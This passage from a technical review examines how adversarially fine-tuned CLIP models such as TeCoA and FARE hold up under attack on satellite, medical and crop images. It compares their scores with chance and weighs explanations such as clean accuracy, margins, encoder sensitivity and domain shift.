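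TeCoA is also worse at classifying the specialised images before any attack, which unavoidably lowers its robust accuracy on them. The retained share allows for this by counting only the images that TeCoA classifies correctly when they are unaltered. Under attack, TeCoA still correctly classifies more than half of these images for ordinary pictures, compared with about one in six for skin lesions, one in seven for leaves and one in forty for satellite tiles.

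Results on DTD, a collection of texture photographs and one of the eight ordinary sets, suggest that low clean accuracy doesn't fully explain low robustness. A model with low clean accuracy might get even its correct answers by small margins, so that any attack would change them. But TeCoA's clean accuracy on DTD is only 34.0%, not far above its 26.9% on skin, and it retains 55% of its DTD accuracy under attack.

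Another of the eight, a set of car photographs whose classes are makes and models, falls between ordinary and specialised. TeCoA has a clean accuracy of 48.7% on it but retains only 26% of that under attack. At the larger ℓ2 budget of 1.0 it retains 7% on cars, less than its 10% on skin lesions. Cars are common on the web, so unfamiliar images can't be the problem. Perhaps it is hard to distinguish similar-looking classes robustly, which several of the specialised datasets also require. The overall gap between ordinary and specialised sets still persists at the larger budget, where TeCoA retains 26% on average across the ordinary sets, 4% on leaves and nothing on satellite tiles.

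### Fine-tuning does most of the damage on satellite tiles

Schlarmann and colleagues tested a larger CLIP, ViT-L/14, with ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. The table gives its clean accuracy and its accuracy under attack at each budget on satellite tiles (EuroSAT) and tissue patches (PCAM).

| Model | EuroSAT | PCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.6% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 52.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 26.1% / 12.8% / 7.7% | 49.9% / 40.0% / 16.0% |
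| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 25.4% / 6.2% / 0.5% | 50.0% / 41.9% / 17.2% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 22.5% / 8.0% / 6.6% | 50.0% / 48.8% / 44.0% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 18.3% / 12.8% / 11.1% | 50.0% / 50.2% / 50.2% |
| Always naming the commonest class | about 11% | about 50% |

The largest EuroSAT classes each have 3,000 of the 27,000 tiles, so a program that always answered "forest" would be right 11.1% of the time. FARE also scores 11.1% at 4/255. The best attacked score in the EuroSAT column is 12.8%. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked 1,000 images per dataset, so sampling error is about two points either way, and 12.8% is not clearly above 11.1%.

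FARE training at 4/255 removed most of the model's accuracy on EuroSAT before any attack, lowering clean accuracy by 44.3 points. The attack at 4/255 then lowered it by another 7.2 points. Averaged over all 13 test sets, the attack lowered accuracy more than training did, by 28.7 points compared with 12.0.

The milder version of FARE, trained at 2/255, lost 37.2 points of clean accuracy on EuroSAT's satellite tiles, but no more than 8.6 on any of the other 12 sets. EuroSAT alone accounts for nearly half of its average loss across all 13 sets.

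Some of this damage comes from fine-tuning on photographs, even unperturbed ones. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on unaltered TinyImageNet images as a comparison for their retrained versions of the adversarial methods. Clean accuracy on EuroSAT fell from 42.6% to 27.6%. TeCoA training on TinyImageNet lowered it to 16.6%, so ordinary fine-tuning could account for more than half of the loss. Across their 16 test sets, ordinary fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by less than six points on average.

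The average clean accuracy in these papers suggests that making CLIP robust reduces its accuracy only modestly. On EuroSAT's satellite images, however, the robust model loses most of its usefulness, even when no one attacks it.

### How a classifier that ignores the image can look robust

FARE trained at 4/255 scores about 50% on tissue patches with or without an attack, most likely because it gives nearly every patch the same answer. For example, if 502 of the 1,000 attacked patches are healthy, always answering "healthy" would score the 50.2% in the table. The clean figure differs slightly because Schlarmann and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the whole test set.

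With two classes, it is easy to see how this could happen. Let t̂₁ and t̂₂ be the embeddings of the tumour prompt and the healthy prompt, scaled to length one. The zero-shot rule then answers "tumour" when

φ(x) · (t̂₁ − t̂₂) > 0.

This condition divides the embedding space in two with a flat boundary. If fine-tuning places the embeddings of all tissue patches in a small region on one side, the classifier gives every patch the same label. To change a patch's label, an attacker has to move its embedding across the boundary, and adversarial training has made embeddings harder to move.

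The scores fit this account well. When the budget doubled from 2/255 to 4/255, the number of correctly classified patches didn't change, while the same model's average over the 13 test sets fell from 45.9% to 32.4%. If a model's predictions depended on the patches but it couldn't recognise a tumour, its clean accuracy would also be about 50%, but a larger budget should make at least some of its correct predictions wrong.

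However, accuracy alone cannot prove that the model gives every image the same answer, especially under the single attack used on PCAM. Schlarmann and colleagues did not publish a confusion matrix, which counts how often the model gives each answer for each true class, or the accuracy for each class. Either would settle the question, because a constant classifier puts every image in one column of the matrix and scores 100% on one class and 0% on the other.

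The two models trained at 2/255 also have a clean accuracy of about 50% on PCAM, but attacks at 4/255 reduce it to 16.0% for TeCoA and 17.2% for FARE. Since the attacks changed so many of their answers, those answers must depend on the image, but the models seem to respond to tissue features that have little to do with tumours. FARE's 50.2% is therefore no more useful to a pathologist than 17.2%, because neither model can find a tumour.

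Something similar may be happening on EuroSAT. Xing, Zhao and Sebe tested a TeCoA model trained at 1/255. When they raised the attack budget from 1/255 to 4/255, its accuracy on photographs of pets fell from 38.4% to 0.9%, as one would expect when the attack is four times larger than any the model trained on. Its accuracy on EuroSAT's satellite tiles fell only from 12.0% to 9.8%.

At the larger budget, TeCoA retains 59% of its clean accuracy on EuroSAT and 41% on PCAM. These are the highest shares among the 16 datasets, followed by 28% on STL-10, which has ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The high shares are more likely because TeCoA gives the same one or two answers for most satellite tiles and tissue patches than because it is most robust on them. It must give more than one answer on EuroSAT, because its clean accuracy of 16.6% is higher than any single answer would score.

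Xing, Zhao and Sebe also added random noise to clean images and measured how far the embedding moved relative to its length. Adversarial fine-tuning reduced this movement by orders of magnitude. They argue that this lower sensitivity makes the models both robust and less expressive. The result fits the idea that embeddings of different tiles have become hard to tell apart, but it isn't direct evidence, because the test measured how the encoder responds to noise, not how it distinguishes between tiles.

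These scores also inflate the averages. TeCoA trained and attacked at 4/255 averages 10.0% over the 16 datasets. EuroSAT (10.7%) and PCAM (44.1%) together contribute about a third of the sum behind that average.

### Why TeCoA scores 0.6% in one study and about 12% in others

Choi and colleagues found that TeCoA classified 0.6% of satellite tiles correctly under attack. Other researchers report about 12% or 13% for nominally the same method.

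| Study | Version of CLIP | TeCoA's training | Attack | Clean accuracy on EuroSAT | Robust accuracy on EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | ImageNet, ℓ2 | PGD, 100 steps, ℓ2 0.5 | 25.0% | 0.6% |
| Schlarmann and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 2/255 | First two attacks of AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 26.1% | 12.8% |
| Xing, Zhao and Sebe | ViT-B/32 | TinyImageNet, ℓ∞ 1/255 | PGD, 10 steps, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 16.6% | 12.0% |
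| Xing and colleagues (AdvFLYP) | ViT-B/32 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 1/255 | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 27.0% | 13.1% |

*Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also reports 12.0% for TeCoA and 12.6% for PMG-AFT. These figures and the clean accuracies match those of Xing, Zhao and Sebe after rounding, so they are almost certainly the same measurements rather than a second confirmation.

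Several of the differences between the studies can't explain the gap:

- Model size can't, because three of the four used ViT-B/32.
- Prompts and image selection probably can't, because undefended CLIP has a clean accuracy of 42.6% both in Choi and colleagues and in Xing, Zhao and Sebe.
- Sample size can't, because a model with a true robust accuracy of 12% would get about 60 of 500 tiles right, not three.
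- Attack strength explains little. In the AdvFLYP study by Xing and colleagues, switching from ten-step PGD to AutoAttack lowered TeCoA's score on EuroSAT only from 15.4% to 13.1%.

The remaining difference is the norm used in training and in the attack. On the eight ordinary datasets that Choi and colleagues also used, AdvFLYP reports an average of 41.5% for TeCoA under PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. The corresponding ℓ2 average is 36.8%. The two tests are about equally hard on everyday photographs, so ℓ2 attacks aren't simply harsher, but on satellite tiles the scores under PGD differ by a factor of 25.

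One possible explanation is that a model trained against ℓ∞ attacks assigns most satellite tiles to a few classes, which keeps its score near 11% however strong the attack is. A model trained against ℓ2 attacks may still tell the tiles apart, but by details that an attacker can easily change, so its score falls to zero. FARE trained at 2/255 fits the second pattern under ℓ∞ attacks, with 25.4% clean accuracy and 0.5% at 4/255. But the clean accuracies of the two ImageNet-trained ViT-B/32 models, 25.0% and 27.0%, don't suggest that only one of them assigns most tiles to a few classes. Attacking the same weights under both norms and counting how often the model predicts each class would test the explanation.

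The disagreement hardly matters to a user. At 0.6% accuracy, the model is almost always wrong under attack, and at 13.1% it is about two percentage points better than a program that predicts without using the image.

### Newer training methods on the same tiles

The AdvFLYP study gives the most recent comparison of fine-tuned models on EuroSAT. All attacks in this table use an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255.

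| Method | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 38.3% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| FARE | 28.7% | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| TeCoA | 27.0% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| PMG-AFT | 24.4% | 14.7% | 12.8% |
| TGA-ZSR | 30.0% | 14.4% | 0.1% |
| AdvFLYP, contrastive loss only | 23.8% | 5.8% | 4.7% |
| AdvFLYP, full version | 24.4% | 12.9% | 11.5% |

None of these methods clearly beats chance under AutoAttack. TeCoA, the oldest of the adversarial methods, does best, and the full version of AdvFLYP is as accurate as a classifier that always gives the same answer. Training on captioned web pictures, which cover a wider range of subjects than ImageNet, raised AdvFLYP's average over 14 datasets but did not help on satellite tiles. Clean accuracy is no better than after training on ImageNet.

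The retained share hides how weak these results are, because chance makes up so much of a ten-class score. A simple correction subtracts the chance level from both accuracies:

(robust accuracy − chance) / (clean accuracy − chance).

The next table applies it to TeCoA under AutoAttack, on EuroSAT and on two sets of everyday pictures that also have ten classes.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Retained share | Retained share above chance |
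|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite tiles) | 27.0% | 13.1% | 49% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures of animals and vehicles) | 70.6% | 35.4% | 50% | 42% |
| STL-10 (larger pictures of similar subjects) | 91.5% | 74.9% | 82% | 80% |

By the ordinary retained share, TeCoA is as robust on satellite tiles as on CIFAR-10, but with chance removed it keeps less than a third as much. This correction is too severe if the model uses the image, because an attack can push such a model well below chance, as it did with FARE here. The true retained share for EuroSAT is probably between 13% and 49%, and only a count of the model's answers could narrow that range.

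Among these studies, only Xing, Zhao and Sebe report 2025 figures for tissue that can be compared with the earlier ones. At 1/255, TeCoA scores 48.2%, PMG-AFT 46.2% and FARE 16.2%, with clean accuracies between 50.0% and 52.5%. Always giving the same answer would score 50%, so none of these models has shown that it can classify tissue images even without an attack.

### What the common test suites cover

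Xing, Zhao and Sebe used a suite of 16 datasets that has become standard in this field. Six cover general objects (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10, ImageNet, Caltech-101 and Caltech-256), four cover pets, flowers, food and cars, and two cover scenes and countries. Xing and colleagues class the remaining four, which are aircraft, textures, EuroSAT and PCAM, as domain-specific. But the aircraft and textures are ordinary photographs, so only EuroSAT and PCAM contain images that come from instruments or need an expert to read them. None of the 16 datasets covers skin lesions, X-rays or crop diseases.

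Later versions of the suite, such as those used in the AdvFLYP study and by Zhu and colleagues, drop PCAM. This makes the averages easier to interpret but leaves the suite with no medical images.

Most tests of whether robustness survives domain shift use unusual pictures of familiar objects. The pilot benchmark of CLIP by Wang, Jia and colleagues relies on such shifts, and the AdvFLYP study includes four variants of ImageNet. PMG-AFT's results on those variants, under PGD at 1/255, show why the variants are a poor guide to robustness on satellite or medical images.

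| Test set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 61.7% | 39.4% | 64% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 59.9% | 41.0% | 68% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 36.9% | 25.1% | 68% |
| Objects in odd poses and places | 21.5% | 9.6% | 45% |
| Photographs chosen because standard models fail on them | 12.3% | 3.0% | 24% |

These sets have between 113 and 1,000 classes in common with ImageNet, so random guessing contributes almost nothing to accuracy. PMG-AFT retains as much of its accuracy on sketches as on photographs, even though sketches look very different from its training images. This suggests that domain shift alone doesn't destroy robustness. The sketches still show the same subjects as the training images. A sketch of a dog has a dog's outline, and "dog" is one of the classes used in the model's adversarial training. A satellite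 tile of pasture has no familiar outline, and ImageNet has no class for it. A good result on sketches is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would do on satellite tiles or tissue.

### How little is known about crops

The agricultural evidence here comes from one dataset in one study. Choi and colleagues sampled about 500 leaf images from a dataset with 38 classes, or about 13 per class if the classes were equally represented. TeCoA classified roughly 80 of them correctly before the attack and 11 after it. These results show that TeCoA's protection largely failed on these images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, but not which crops or diseases are most vulnerable or whether the result would hold under ℓ∞ attacks. The flower photographs are the closest thing to agricultural images in the standard suite, but recognising a species by its blossom is a different task from recognising a disease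 by the spots on a leaf.

The CropDiseases images are also a problem. They come from PlantVillage, a collection of single leaves photographed against plain backgrounds. In *Uncovering Bias in the PlantVillage Dataset* (2022), Noyan trained a classifier on eight background pixels from each image, and it named the correct class 49.0% of the time. The backgrounds evidently differ between classes, probably because the photographers shot one crop or disease at a time under the same conditions.

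Zero-shot CLIP has little opportunity to exploit this leak, because it never trains on the dataset and a prompt naming a disease doesn't describe the background. Its low clean accuracy of 20.9% also suggests that it doesn't. The leak is a much bigger concern for a model fine-tuned on PlantVillage, which could reach high clean accuracy, and even high robust accuracy, by learning to recognise backgrounds, and then fail on leaves photographed in a field. A convincing test of robustness for agriculture would need field photographs taken by different people on different farms, with every class photographed under similar conditions.

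## Explanations of why unfamiliar imagery is easier to attack

Robust versions of CLIP could fail on satellite tiles, skin lesions and diseased leaves for four reasons:

1. They classify fewer of these images correctly to begin with.
2. Their correct answers win by smaller margins.
3. The image encoder reacts more strongly to small pixel changes in unfamiliar images.
4. Adversarial training protected only the kind of image it used, mostly everyday photographs.

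All four explanations can be true at once, and the fourth could cause the second and third. Low clean accuracy explains more than half of the gap Choi and colleagues measured, but not all of it. The best-controlled evidence on the rest of the gap supports the fourth explanation, although it comes from conventional classifiers rather than zero-shot models.

### Fewer correct answers to begin with

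A model with low clean accuracy has few correct predictions for an attack to overturn. *Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Domain Generalization* (Vogt-Lowell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that zero-shot CLIP with ViT-B/32 correctly classified 16.3% of one test set and 17.8% of another from FMoW, a large collection of satellite images. Random guessing would get 1.6%. Fine-tuning the same model on labelled FMoW images raised its accuracy to 60.9% and 55.6%, so the images contain enough information for much higher accuracy than the zero-shot model achieved.

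In the figures from Choi and colleagues, TeCoA kept 56% of its clean accuracy under attack on ordinary pictures. If it had kept the same share on satellite tiles, it would have scored 14.0% instead of 0.6%. Lower clean accuracy therefore accounts for about 63% of the 36-point gap under attack between ordinary pictures and satellite tiles. The same calculation gives 67% for skin lesions and 80% for leaves. The remainder still matters, since 14.0% is 23 times as high as 0.6%.

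It is less clear whether clean accuracy falls because of unfamiliar images or unfamiliar class names. In *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and gave 33 other datasets two scores for how much they differed from ImageNet. One score measured how unusual the images were. The other measured how much probability CLIP gave to a dataset's own class names when they were mixed with ImageNet's.

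The average of the two scores predicted the fine-tuned model's performance on unattacked images fairly well, with a correlation of −0.756. The text score alone was a weaker predictor (−0.608), and the image score alone predicted almost nothing (−0.099). Unfamiliar labels may therefore matter more than unfamiliar pictures, although the text score also depends on the images, because CLIP computes the probabilities behind it from image embeddings.

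### How far a correct answer lies from the boundary

The second and third explanations are two parts of one calculation. Let z be an image's embedding, t_y the embedding of the correct class's prompt and t_k that of a rival class, all scaled to length one. As with the tumour and healthy prompts earlier, CLIP prefers y to k when the product ⟨z, t_y − t_k⟩ is positive, and the boundary between the two classes is flat. It lies at right angles to t_y − t_k, so the distance from z to the boundary is

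d = ⟨z, t_y − t_k⟩ / ‖t_y − t_k‖, where ‖t_y − t_k‖ = √(2 − 2⟨t_y, t_k⟩).

An attacker has to move the embedding at least this far but can only change pixels. Suppose that, for this image, no perturbation δ within the budget moves the embedding by more than K times the size of δ. K is the encoder's local sensitivity. A successful perturbation then satisfies

‖δ‖ ≥ d / K.

With more than two classes, the smallest d over all the rivals counts.

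The table applies this to two invented images, assuming that K is 0.1 for an ℓ2 perturbation.

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the correct text | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Similarity to the rival text | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Similarity between the two texts | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Distance to the boundary | 0.08 / 0.707 = 0.113 | 0.01 / 0.316 = 0.032 |
| Smallest pixel change that could succeed | 1.13 | 0.32 |

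An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 cannot change the answer for image A, but it might for image B. If the encoder were 3.6 times as sensitive to changes in image A, that image's minimum would also fall to 0.32. A small margin and a sensitive encoder weaken the guarantee in the same way, so robust accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which is responsible.

The result is only a lower bound, because the direction in which the embedding moves most easily may not lead to the boundary. An attack on image B could therefore need a much larger change than 0.32. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to measure d and K for individual photographs and satellite tiles.

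### Crowded class texts do not settle the matter

Specialised classes often have similar names. EuroSAT, for example, has one class for annual crops and another for permanent crops. Even if their prompts lie close together, this does not necessarily leave less room for error, because the numerator and denominator of d both tend to shrink as two prompts move closer.

In the example, raising the similarity between the texts from 0.75 to 0.95 divides the denominator by 2.2. If the numerator had also shrunk by a factor of 2.2, from 0.08 to 0.036, image B would be exactly as far from the boundary as image A. Image B is closer because its numerator is smaller by a factor of eight. The distance depends on how strongly the image's embedding leans in the direction that separates the two texts, which the texts alone don't determine.

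Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, found that CLIP's text embeddings for different classes are close together. For the 100 everyday class names of CIFAR-100, the average cosine similarity between text embeddings ranged from 0.70 to 0.78 across five versions of CLIP. They then adversarially trained a small image classifier to move each image's embedding towards its class's text embedding. After 200 passes through the data, it was far less accurate than a classifier trained towards evenly spread targets, whose average similarity was about zero.

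The LAAT method spreads the text embeddings out before training. It rotates the cluster of embeddings so that its centre is at the pole of a sphere, widens each embedding's angle from the pole until the outermost one reaches 90 degrees, and rotates everything back. Similar classes remain neighbours, but the average similarity falls to between 0.20 and 0.25. A classifier trained with these targets had robust accuracy close to that of one trained with evenly spread targets.

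The formula for d shows why spreading helped. If training brings an image's embedding all the way to its own class text, d is half the distance between the two texts, which is 0.33 when their similarity is 0.78 and 0.63 when it is 0.20. Crowding therefore reduces d by nearly half in such a model.

However, CLIP's image embeddings are far from their class texts. Waseda and colleagues measured an average similarity of only 0.285, and TeCoA just requires an image's embedding to be closer to its own text than to the others. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that crowding may explain TeCoA's weakness at larger budgets, but their experiment is weak evidence for this because it used a different training goal.

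Crowding is also a poor explanation for the difference between everyday and specialised images. Even random sentences from Wikipedia were highly similar to one another in CLIP's text encoders, so everyday class names are crowded too.

### Does the encoder react more strongly to unfamiliar images?

Xing, Zhao and Sebe found that FARE stays more sensitive to pixel noise than TeCoA and PMG-AFT, and they attribute its lower robustness to this. This shows that sensitivity differs between models, but the third explanation requires one model to be more sensitive to some kinds of image than to others. Random noise is also an imperfect measure of sensitivity, because K depends on the worst direction and noise rarely points that way.

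The evidence on whether the type of image affects robustness comes from conventional medical classifiers. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 networks on three two-class tasks, using retina photographs, chest X-rays and skin lesion images. Clean accuracy was between 88% and 94%, and a PGD attack with a perturbation size of 1/255 reduced it to below 0.5% on all three.

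Ma and colleagues offer two explanations, the first of which is texture. They mapped which pixels affected the loss most, and in some medical images these pixels covered a much larger area than in natural images, which would give an attacker more places to make an effective change. They concede that texture is only a partial explanation, since some natural images also have complex textures.

They put more weight on the second explanation, that the networks are too complex for the task. They moved images by up to 8/255 in each of two adversarial directions and plotted the loss. It rose very steeply around medical images and stayed fairly flat around natural ones. They attribute the steepness to using a large network for a simple task, but they used ResNet-50 throughout, so this is an inference from the plots. Comparing large and small networks on the same images would have tested it directly.

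Their claim that medical images are easier to attack than natural ones is also weakly supported. They compare their budget of 1/255 with the budgets above 8/255 that natural images often require. But the 8/255 figure comes from another study's targeted attacks, which must produce one chosen wrong class, while their own attacks could produce any wrong answer. Undefended CLIP's accuracy also falls to almost zero at 1/255 on test sets of mostly everyday photographs.

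Another of their results supports the third explanation better. Simple detectors used the network's internal features to tell attacked medical images from clean ones, with a ranking score above 98% (chance is 50%). Earlier studies of natural images often reported scores below 80% for some attacks. This suggests that attacks push the features of medical images further from their normal range, although the attacker in this test did not try to evade the detectors.

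Vision transformers, the type of network in the ViT versions of CLIP, are also very sensitive on medical images. Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, changed the pixels of one image x to make its embedding match that of a target image from another class. They used a version of PGD to minimise

L = ½ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x_target)‖².

A fine-tuned transformer's accuracy on retina photographs graded for diabetic eye disease fell from 81.3% to between 5% and 6% under adversarial attack. Allowing pixel changes five times as large made almost no further difference.

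The altered images' embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 with those of their targets and only 0.34 with those of the original images. For embeddings of length one, a similarity of 0.34 corresponds to a distance of 1.15, about ten times image A's distance to the boundary in the invented example. If an encoder is that sensitive, modest differences in margin would offer little protection against attacks.

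Shams and colleagues did not run the same test on everyday photographs, so the result doesn't show that medical images are easier to attack. Their figures for skin lesions also need caution, because they report that 51.5% of the altered images kept their correct label and 73.5% took the target's label. These add up to more than 100%, which is impossible if each target came from a different class than the image being altered.

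### Similar images with different labels

Two scans can look almost identical and still have different diagnoses. A small tumour changes the label of a breast scan but little else in it, and Dong and colleagues note that the regions that distinguish medical classes usually occupy only a few pixels. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, measure this property as label sharpness:

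K_F = max |y_j − y_k| / ‖x_j − x_k‖.

K_F is the largest value, over all pairs in a balanced sample of 1,000 images, of the difference in labels divided by the distance between the images. Each label y is 0 or 1, so pairs with the same label give zero, and K_F is one divided by the distance between the two closest images with different labels. It is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for radiology and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for natural images, so that distance is about two and a half times as large for natural images as for radiology.

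The link to attacks has three steps:

1. A network that fits all its training labels has to change its answer between these similar images, so it must be at least that steep somewhere.
2. With enough training data, the network's steepness approaches K_F.
3. A network cannot change its answer within a distance that is inversely proportional to its steepness, so the guaranteed safe distance shrinks in proportion to 1/K_F.

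The argument is weakest between its second and third steps. The second step concerns real images, but the third requires the network to be no steeper on perturbed images, which are not in the training data, than on real ones. Konz and Mazurowski assume that the network meets this requirement.

In tests of six convolutional networks on seven radiology datasets and four natural-image datasets, FGSM attacks raised the loss more on datasets with higher label sharpness. The correlation ranged from 0.47 to 0.77 across the six networks at a perturbation size of 1/255, and from 0.18 to 0.58 at 8/255. These correlations pool two groups of datasets that differ in many ways, so another difference between radiology and natural images could be responsible. A dataset of skin lesions, which share features with both groups, often fell between them.

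Label sharpness probably can't directly explain failures at 1/255. A label sharpness of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ means that the closest two scans with different diagnoses are 4,000 units apart. Even if one unit is a single brightness step, an attack at 1/255 can move a full-size image by at most 388 units. That is about a tenth of the smallest distance between real scans with different diagnoses, at least in samples of this size, so the attack must be exploiting the network's behaviour between real images.

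The theory also assumes that a network fits the labels of the dataset on which it is attacked. Zero-shot CLIP was not trained on those labels, so there is no reason to expect its steepness to approach their K_F. The loss-surface explanation from Ma and colleagues has the same limitation, because it attributes the vulnerability to training a large network on a simple task. The texture explanation avoids this limitation, because texture is a property of the images and could affect any encoder.

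### Robustness that stays with the training images

If adversarial training protects only images like those in the training set, robustness should fall when the images change but the task stays the same. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *OODRobustBench* on 706 robust classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They kept the classes but changed the test images in 23 ways, such as adding fog or blur or using a newly collected test set. Against ℓ∞ attacks, average robust accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 27 on ImageNet.

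A model's robust accuracy on the original images predicted its robust accuracy on the changed ones. For most of the changes, a straight line explained more than 90% of the variation between models. The relationship was weaker for noise, fog, contrast, artistic renditions and photographs chosen for being difficult. In fog, a gain of ten points on ordinary ImageNet pictures came with a gain of only about one point on the foggy ones. Li, Wang and colleagues extended the lines to estimate that a model with perfect robustness on ImageNet would average only 43% on the changed images, although no existing model is close enough to perfect to check this.

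This pattern doesn't hold for CLIP on satellite images, where AdvFLYP scores lower than TeCoA despite having a higher average. New classes may explain the difference, since all 23 changes kept the original classes.

In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) come closest to isolating the fourth explanation with specialised images. They adversarially trained classifiers to find tumours in images of tissue from several hospitals, then tested them on images from a hospital not used in training. They did the same with four datasets of more familiar images. The table gives accuracy without an attack and under AutoAttack at 2/255.

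| Images | Familiar source, clean / attacked | Retained share | New source, clean / attacked | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches (PACS) | 92.8% / 76.0% | 82% | 75.3% / 56.7% | 75% |
| Household and office objects (OfficeHome) | 72.0% / 52.3% | 73% | 52.2% / 34.0% | 65% |
| Photographs from several older datasets (VLCS) | 79.7% / 58.8% | 74% | 69.2% / 47.1% | 68% |
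| Wildlife cameras (TerraIncognita) | 71.6% / 52.9% | 74% | 27.5% / 4.0% | 14% |
| Tissue (CAMELYON17) | 95.3% / 83.3% | 87% | 91.4% / 61.0% | 67% |

On tissue images, clean accuracy fell by only 3.9 points at the new hospital, but robust accuracy fell by 22.3 points. The small loss of clean accuracy can't explain much of that drop, and the labels and the type of image were the same. At least part of the robustness was therefore specific to the hospitals in the training data. Most of it still carried over, so tissue images can be protected to some extent.

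Robustness can collapse even on images that aren't specialised. On wildlife camera images, where the animals were the same and only the locations changed, the model kept just 14% of its clean accuracy under attack, about as little as TeCoA keeps on leaves and skin lesions.

The visual difference between two sets of images is a poor guide to how much robustness will carry over from one to the other. Alhamoud and colleagues compared certified robustness to shifting and resizing across the four image styles in PACS. Photographs differed most from the other three styles by a standard measure of visual similarity, but robustness carried over to them best. This may be because the networks were probably pretrained on ImageNet, so their training had already included photographs.

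All these classifiers were trained on labelled examples of the classes in the test. Robust versions of CLIP are tested on new images and new classes at the same time, which could make the loss larger. Robust training on X-rays tests more directly whether a lack of suitable training images is the problem.

### What else changes with the domain

Comparisons of everyday and specialised datasets usually vary several things besides the imagery. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) uses six practical datasets, including satellite tiles, melanomas and diseased cassava leaves. These datasets have between two and 28 classes and use four different performance measures.

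The number of classes affects robustness even when the images come from one source. Ma and colleagues trained chest X-ray classifiers with two, three and four classes, and under an FGSM attack at 0.3/255 their accuracy was 16.3%, 10.1% and 3.0% respectively. More classes mean more decision boundaries, and so a better chance that one is close to a given image. But the added classes (masses and nodules) may also be harder to recognise, since clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 84.3%. Class count can't explain CLIP's failure on EuroSAT, which has ten classes, as do CIFAR-10 and STL-10.

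Resolution can't explain that failure either. EuroSAT's tiles are 64 pixels wide before enlargement and CIFAR-10's are only 32, yet TeCoA keeps far more of its above-chance accuracy on CIFAR-10. Resizing all images to the same dimensions, as Konz and Mazurowski did, doesn't equalise the detail in them.

Label difficulty is harder to rule out. Grades of eye disease differ only by degree, so they are harder to tell apart than a dog and a truck. Prompt wording is a problem only for zero-shot models. Changing it shifts the text embeddings of the classes, which changes the classification margin even if the images stay the same.

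| Study | Zero-shot model | Everyday and specialised images | Same number of classes | Same labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Konz and Mazurowski | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | No | Everyday only | Yes | Yes |
| Alhamoud and colleagues, tissue test | No | Specialised only | Yes | Yes |

None of these studies changes only the kind of image shown to a zero-shot model while keeping class count, label difficulty, prompts and resolution fixed. Satellite images of the same land types from different regions or sensors would be a better starting point for such a study than the hospital test. The hospital test has a good design, because the same two prompts would work for every hospital, but the zero-shot models in the attack studies are at or near chance on tumour patches, so they have almost no real accuracy for an attack to remove.

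## Models trained on medical and satellite images

Ordinary training on medical or satellite images raises clean accuracy but probably leaves the model vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Adversarial fine-tuning on chest X-rays gives some robustness that carries over to X-rays from other hospitals, although this robustness is weak on two of the three collections tested. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with a zero-shot model for tissue, satellite or crop images.

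### What the specialised models learn from

Several research groups have trained CLIP-style models on specialised material:

- BiomedCLIP learned from 15 million images and captions in scientific articles.
- MedCLIP learned from medical images and text that need not belong together, which lets it use images without reports and reports without images.
- PLIP learned from 208,414 captioned tissue images, many of them posted by pathologists on Twitter.
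- CONCH learned from 1.17 million captioned tissue images, from hospitals as well as online sources.
- RemoteCLIP learned from satellite and aerial images, many with captions generated from existing labels.

The figures for PLIP and CONCH come from *Few-Shot Learning from Gigapixel Images via Hierarchical Vision-Language Alignment and Modeling* (2025). Even BiomedCLIP was trained on less than 4% as many image-text pairs as CLIP.

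The gain in clean accuracy can be large. Al Majzoub, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?*, classified one set of tissue images with ten prompt wordings. CLIP's balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, ranged from 15.0% to 26.2%, and PLIP's from 50.8% to 65.1%. Some of this advantage could come from test images that were in PLIP's training data. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) notes that it is unknown whether PLIP's training images overlap with the colorectal tissue collections used in that study.

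The gain is smaller for satellite images. *RemoteCLIP* (2023) reports average improvements over CLIP of 2.9, 6.4 and 5.6 percentage points for three image encoders across 12 datasets. RemoteCLIP did worse than CLIP on some datasets.

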